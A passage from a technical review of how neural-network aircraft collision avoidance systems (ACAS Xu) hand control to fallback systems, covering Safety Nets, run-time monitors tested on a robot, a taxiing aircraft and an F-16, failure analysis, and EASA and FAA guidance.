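The network therefore loses control when $p_N$ rises above $p_F+c$, and regains it only when $p_N$ falls below $p_F-c'$. Between these values, the system already in control stays in control. This works like the switching cost that makes the network less likely to reverse its own advice.

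Without such a gap, control could switch between the two systems many times in one encounter. Suppose a monitor raises a warning in 20 percent of the seconds, at random, and returns control to the network as soon as the warning stops. Control would switch about nine times in 30 seconds. If the network commands a left turn and the fallback commands a right turn, the aircraft might hardly turn.

A warning can stop while the problem continues. On Air France 447, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. The stall warning needs those readings, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

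Agreement between sensors can be misleading too. In seven of BEA's 13 comparison cases, the crew switched the autopilot back on during the event. In two of these, the two airspeeds the computers relied on agreed, but both were wrong. The flight directors, which display the pitch and roll the pilot should follow, came back automatically once two airspeeds had agreed for about a second. On Air France 447 they disappeared and reappeared several times, with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute at one point and 1,400 later. BEA thinks the flight directors may have made the crew believe that their actions were right.

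For collision avoidance, a simple rule is to leave the fallback in control until the aircraft are safely moving apart. An encounter lasts about a minute, so this has little downside. The rule would be harder to justify if a fault lasted for hours and the fallback handled some intruders badly.

Like Lamport's "undecided" output, the monitor has its own decision boundary. At the threshold, $p_N$ equals $p_F+c$, so both choices carry the same risk. A mistake near the threshold therefore adds little risk if the risk estimates are good.

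### Why not always use the fallback

The usual argument for letting the network have control when the fallback is more dependable is that a combined system can have the strengths of both. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Sha illustrates this with sorting. A fast program that engineers have not proved correct sorts the list, and a slow one that they have proved correct takes over only if the fast one finishes late or gives a list that is out of order.

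In collision avoidance, a very cautious fallback can be safer against one intruder but turn so often that it endangers other aircraft. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 encounters, the network turns unnecessarily in 5 percent and the fallback would do so in 50 percent. One unnecessary turn in 2,000 leads to a near mid-air collision with a third aircraft. The combined system hands control to the fallback in 3 percent of encounters. These encounters contain half of the network's near mid-air collisions with the original intruder, and the fallback prevents most of those collisions.

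| System in control | Near mid-air collisions with the intruder | Unnecessary turns | Near mid-air collisions caused by those turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 2.0 | 500 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Fallback only | 1.0 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Network with fallback | 1.2 | 635 | 0.32 | 1.52 |

The fallback is twice as safe as the network against the original intruder, but keeping it always in control is the most dangerous choice. Switching to it only after a good warning reduces the total risk by about a third.

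A fallback may also cover fewer situations. Landing a drone prevents it from hitting another aircraft but also stops it from making deliveries. A fallback that avoids collisions by climbing or descending may be excellent when the intruder's altitude is known reliably and the aircraft can change altitude fast enough, but useless otherwise.

The objection is much stronger if the fallback is the full ACAS Xu table. The networks' main advantage over the table is that they need less storage, so an aircraft with room for the table could use it all the time. This would avoid the network's deviations from the table and the delay and risk of switching. A network with a fallback makes more sense on an aircraft that cannot store the full table, so the fallback has to be something smaller.

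## Fallback systems that have been built and what regulators ask of them

An aircraft that cannot store the full ACAS Xu table may still have room for the entries that the network gets wrong. Researchers have built fallbacks, called Safety Nets, that store these entries. They find the entries by comparing the network with the table before flight, so the aircraft does not have to check the network's outputs in the air. Projects on a wheeled robot, a taxiing aircraft and an F-16 instead use a monitor that decides whether to switch to a fallback while the machine is moving.

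### Storing only the entries that the network gets wrong

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) introduced Safety Nets in *Towards certification of a reduced footprint ACAS-Xu system*. According to Christensen and colleagues, the method divides the input space into boxes whose edges lie on the table's grid values. For each box, a verification tool tries to prove that the network gives the same advice as the table throughout. If the tool finds a disagreement or cannot decide, the system stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, a check module returns the table's advice if the current state is in a stored box and runs the network otherwise.

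An undecided box takes up storage but does no harm, so the verification tool can be fast and imprecise. Damour and colleagues tried DeepPoly, which calculates ranges of outputs, and passed the boxes it could not decide to two slower solvers. They covered only the 304,000 boxes with τ at zero and speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. Their two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases, and the stored entries took up 162 and 39 kB.

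Christensen and colleagues report that the networks themselves take up 122 and 218 MB. The first figure looks doubtful, because a network with ten layers of 50 units takes up about 0.1 MB, so 122 MB would hold more than a thousand such networks.

Christensen and colleagues built their own Safety Nets, published in August 2026, by checking grid points instead of boxes. They ran the networks for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified horizontal and vertical systems, at every point in the table and stored each point where the network was wrong.

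| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

They chose the networks after trying two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer and three kinds of unit, with five training runs for each combination. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Wider layers mostly made the results vary more between runs. On a desktop processor, the finished systems take 20 and 46 millionths of a second per decision, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

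This design avoids most of the problems of handing over control. The check module does not have to detect a fault, so detection causes no delay. Alternating between the network and the stored entries does no harm in itself, because both give the table's advice.

### What each guarantee covers

A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point. Damour and colleagues used proofs that cover every state inside a box. Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points, so their system rounds each measured state to the nearest one before choosing an advisory. The advisory always matches the table's at that point, but it can change abruptly midway between two neighbouring points.

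The original table doesn't round like this. It interpolates, which can put the change of advice somewhere else. Suppose that at a bearing of 27 degrees "weak left" scores 8 points more than "clear of conflict", and at the next grid value, 36 degrees, it scores 2 points less. The interpolated lead of "weak left" at bearing $\theta$ is

$$8-\frac{10}{9}(\theta-27)$$

which reaches zero at 34.2 degrees. The Safety Net changes its advice at 31.5 degrees. Between those bearings it advises "clear of conflict" where the interpolated table would order a turn.

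Christensen and colleagues claim "100% correct" outputs, but explain that this applies only to points on the grid and that they deliberately departed from the original systems by rounding. They leave a guarantee for points between those on the grid to future work.

HCAS rounds bearing and distance to a coarse grid, with bearings 9 degrees apart and distances around 10,000 feet spaced 2,000 feet apart. It can therefore treat an intruder 10,000 feet away as up to 1,000 feet nearer or farther and almost 800 feet to one side. Sensor error adds to this. If the true bearing is equally likely to be anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a 6.5-degree error moves it across a boundary about 72 percent of the time. The advice is often the same on both sides of the boundary, but it may differ near a point where the system switches advice.

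Proving properties over whole boxes of inputs removes the need for rounding, but the advice still has to change somewhere in the input range. Neither design corrects sensor errors, because the table would use the same faulty reading and give the same wrong advice. Christensen and colleagues assume that every aircraft in the airspace broadcasts its position by ADS-B, which would make large bearing errors much less common.

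The guarantee also covers only inputs within the grid. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from zero to about 1,013 feet per second. A range check can detect an input outside the grid, but another part of the aircraft must then handle the intruder.

### Whether the network still saves space

Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets are only about nine times smaller than the full HCAS table and six times smaller than the full VCAS table, which take up about 41 MiB and 1.2 GiB at four bytes per score. The reported reductions are larger, at almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. They are misleading because they use a baseline of at least 4 GiB, which is the memory needed for the much larger ACAS Xu tables.

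At this scale, the Safety Net's network adds complexity without saving space compared with a plain list of the best advisory for each grid point. The list would give exactly the same advice, because the Safety Net rounds the state and returns only the best advisory. At one byte per point, the list takes up 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the list to about 17 MiB.

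A network might save space on a larger table. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, or 1.2 GB at one byte per state. If the network still got 99.65 percent of them right, about 4.2 million exceptions would remain, taking up about 90 MB in a compact format. But the exceptions for 40 such networks would take up about 3.5 GB, and the flight computer that Christensen and colleagues use for comparison has 512 MB of memory. They also expect the full policy to be harder to learn, so the share of exceptions could be higher.

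### Monitors that decide during operation

A Safety Net needs a table that gives the right answer for every state. Robots and aircraft that steer by camera, or that meet obstacles nobody listed in advance, have no such table, so their monitors have to predict problems as they develop.

| Machine | What triggers the fallback | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, in simulation | The network could steer the robot into an obstacle | A controller that circles the obstacle |
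| Taxiing aircraft, in simulation | A classifier judges that the camera image will lead to a failure | A second position sensor, or a gradual reduction in speed |
| F-16, in flight | A backup turn would leave too little margin | The backup turn, blended with the pilot's commands |

#### The wheeled robot

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, put obstacles in the way of a small robot whose network had learned to turn a corner from 100 demonstrations without any. Every 0.2 seconds, a tool called POLAR-Express calculated a region containing every position the robot could reach over the next few steps if the network stayed in control. If an obstacle overlapped that region, the fallback took over and steered the robot round it. The network regained control once the overlap ended.

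In the examples Yang and colleagues show, the robot got past both single and multiple obstacles. Predicting further ahead made the system more cautious. With 10 prediction steps, the fallback was in control 27 percent of the time and the whole trip took about 78 seconds. With 30 steps, those figures rose to 32 percent and about 89 seconds. Longer predictions also took longer to calculate. With 15 steps, a check took about 0.26 seconds, too slow for a monitor that must produce a result every 0.2 seconds.

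Yang and colleagues assume the fallback is safe without proving it. They point out that it could take the robot into a state from which the network cannot recover, so returning control needs its own check. Their obstacles are stationary, but a collision avoidance monitor would have to compare the ownship's possible positions with every position a moving intruder could reach.

#### The taxiing aircraft

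In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), a neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a Cessna is from the runway centreline. A simple controller then steers towards the line. The researchers first calculated which positions, headings and light conditions would eventually lead the aircraft off the runway. They then labelled simulated camera images accordingly and trained a second network to recognise the dangerous ones.

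These labels describe what happens to the aircraft, not whether the first network made an error. Some large estimation errors were harmless because the controller corrected the aircraft's path later, while some small ones led it off the runway. A monitor that measured only the size of the error would have raised false alarms about the harmless large errors and missed the harmful small ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues adjusted the monitor's threshold to catch at least 99.5 percent of dangerous images similar to those used for the adjustment. They then tested it at five airports in evening light. The lighting and two of the airports were new to the monitor. It caught 99.2 percent of the dangerous images on average, but 98.1 percent at Newark in clear weather. At San Francisco it caught 99.9 percent but misclassified 28 percent of all the images in clear weather, almost entirely because of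 false alarms. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee doesn't apply to new runways or light conditions.

One fallback replaces the camera's position estimate with one from a second sensor, such as GPS, so that the fallback doesn't depend on the same camera. When Chakraborty and colleagues simulated this, the region of dangerous starting states became much smaller. However, they modeled the second sensor as the true position plus random noise, so they did not test the effect of a persistent error in it.

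The other fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. It cut the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75 to 14.83 percent, a reduction of 42 percent. The remaining failures probably occurred partly because the aircraft slows down gradually. At 25 images per second, stopping from 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds and about 50 metres, and the runway edge in the main example is only 10 metres from the centreline. The monitor also made most of its mistakes near the border between safe and dangerous states, and did poorly with yellow runway lines because it had seen none in training.

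#### The F-16

The F-16 system is the only one of these that has flown. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights in September 2024 with the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. The filter supervised a human pilot, although it was designed to supervise neural networks too. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and where the aircraft could fly.

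The filter repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately. Let $\varphi_b(t,x)$ be the state after $t$ seconds of that turn from state $x$, and let $h$ be the distance from the nearest limit. The function $h_b$ is negative if the aircraft has not completed the turn. The margin is

$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le t\le T}h\big(\varphi_b(t,x)\big),\;h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big)\Big\}$$

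A positive margin means that the aircraft can still complete the turn without crossing a limit, so the state is recoverable. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{turn}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h_I)}$$

If β is 0.5, for example, a margin of 4 gives the pilot's command 86 percent of the weight, and a margin of 1 gives it 39 percent. At zero margin, the turn gets all the weight. Control therefore shifts gradually, and the pilot regains it by flying away from the limit.

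The aircraft completed all 14 test points. In one test it stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push it through both limits. Singletary and colleagues report that acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as the weight λ rose and fell, and the filter sometimes intervened earlier than necessary.

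These tests did not include avoiding another aircraft, which Singletary and colleagues suggest as future work. Blending would be less useful for that task because if the network commands a hard left turn and the fallback a hard right, an equal mixture is straight flight. The guarantee would still hold if the model were accurate, because the fallback gets full control before recovery becomes impossible, but the aircraft would have used up most of its margin before it turned.

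### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can receive bad data, react too late or stop working. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues looked for such failures before building anything. "Run time assurance" is the usual name for a monitor that intervenes to keep a complex controller safe. They analyzed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind a piloted leader.

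The researchers examine the signals between the parts of the system to find how each could cause harm. The system could send a command in the wrong situation, fail to send it, send it too early or too late, or keep it going for too long or too short a time. For each case, the researchers describe how it might happen and write a requirement to prevent it.

The design has three layers of protection. A filter corrects commands that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted area. A separate monitor checks variables such as speed and angle of attack and gives control to a safety pilot if one of them goes out of range. The pilot can also take over at any time.

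Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to intervene only when necessary and to keep its manoeuvres within the limits of the aircraft and the people on board. If the filter fails, it must send an error signal that passes control to the pilot. At the start of a test, the system must check that the aircraft is far enough from the leader and from the edge of the permitted area for the filter to protect it. Both aircraft must check whether the leader's reported position is plausible, and the wingman must tolerate small delays in receiving it.

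The three layers are not fully independent, because the network, the filter, the separate monitor and the pilot's displays all receive the same position reports. A plausible but false report could therefore cause errors in all of them. The pilot can also look out of the window, and Hobbs and colleagues restrict the test to daylight and clear weather. An unmanned aircraft in service would not have that independent check.

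Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to decide how often the filter may miss a danger or raise a false alarm, how often it must run, and how much noise and delay it must tolerate. These numbers determine whether a handover reduces risk, so a list of requirements that omits them is not enough to tell.

### What regulators ask

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed expectations among the documents that Christensen and colleagues discuss. Its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 (2024), lists objectives for developers. Christensen and colleagues quote the ones that bear on input errors:

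| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give numerical limits on how much worse the network could do on new inputs |
| LM-12 | Verify that the trained network is stable across its whole operating range |
| LM-13 | Verify that the trained network is robust in adverse conditions |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Repeat the checks of stability and robustness on the version that will run on the aircraft |

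To show stability, EASA expects evidence from ordinary, unusual and extreme cases. To show robustness, it also expects tests on inputs unlike those in training. Repeating the checks on the final version matters because rounding and different processors can change a network's scores.

Issue 02 is guidance, and its objectives are worded as things the applicant "should" do. Proposed Issue 03 extends the scope from machine learning to AI in general and renumbers the objectives. It keeps separate objectives for the stability and robustness of the trained network but merges them for the network's final version. In August 2026 it was still open for consultation.

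Christensen and colleagues argue that Safety Nets meet these objectives by construction. This is their own assessment, not a decision by EASA. It is most convincing for the objective on new inputs, because every input is rounded to a grid point that they have checked. It is weaker for stability, because they check that the Safety Net gives the table's advice at each grid point but do not compare the advice at neighbouring points. If the table's advice changes sharply between two neighbouring points, the Safety Net's advice does too.

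Engineers could add the missing comparison with little computation. HCAS has about 26 million pairs of neighbouring grid points, counting diagonals. For each pair, they could use the table's scores to calculate how much worse the aircraft would score by following the advice for the wrong point. A sensor error can span more than one grid step, so the comparison would have to extend as far as the expected error.

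The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance, a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. The roadmap sets out plans and principles but does not itself impose requirements on manufacturers. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, deals directly with run-time assurance for aircraft. It is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is preparing a standard for developing machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Christensen and colleagues describe it as forthcoming. They also cite earlier work that presents the evidence for Damour and colleagues' design as a structured safety argument for this standard. Once published, the standard could be accepted by regulators as a way to show compliance, which would give it more force than a voluntary standard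 usually has.

Neural networks used in collision avoidance must meet the ordinary certification rules for aircraft and their equipment, but none of these documents is a binding rule for such networks. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that some machine-learning systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, can fit existing processes up to development assurance level C. Levels B and A, for functions whose failure would be more serious, need methods that those processes do not provide.

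### Whether matching the table is enough

Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal specification, so they consider a network correct if it matches the table everywhere. A match shows that the software does what its designers specified, but does not show that the specification is right. A perfect copy of the ACAS Xu table would also reproduce the near mid-air collisions that occurred when Julian and colleagues simulated the table.

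The best argument for making a Safety Net behave identically to the table is that the evidence for the table could then apply to the Safety Net too, so nobody would need to establish its safety from the beginning. Engineers have already tested the ACAS X tables in simulation, and regulators can examine a table and its assumptions without understanding a network.

But a Safety Net that matches the table at every grid point still behaves differently in flight, partly because it rounds where the original interpolates. Its networks also learn only which advisory is best, so they no longer provide the scores that ACAS X averages over several possible states. The system could instead run once for each possible state and take a weighted vote, but the vote wouldn't account for how bad each mistake would be. If there is a 25 percent chance that the intruder is on a collision course and a 75 percent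 chance that no turn is needed, the vote would select "clear of conflict", even if failing to turn would be ten times as bad as turning unnecessarily.

ACAS X also needs the scores to combine advice about several intruders, so evidence for the complete table-based system does not automatically apply to a Safety Net, even one that agrees with every table entry. Engineers would have to run both systems through the same encounters, with the same persistent sensor errors, and compare how often the aircraft come too close.
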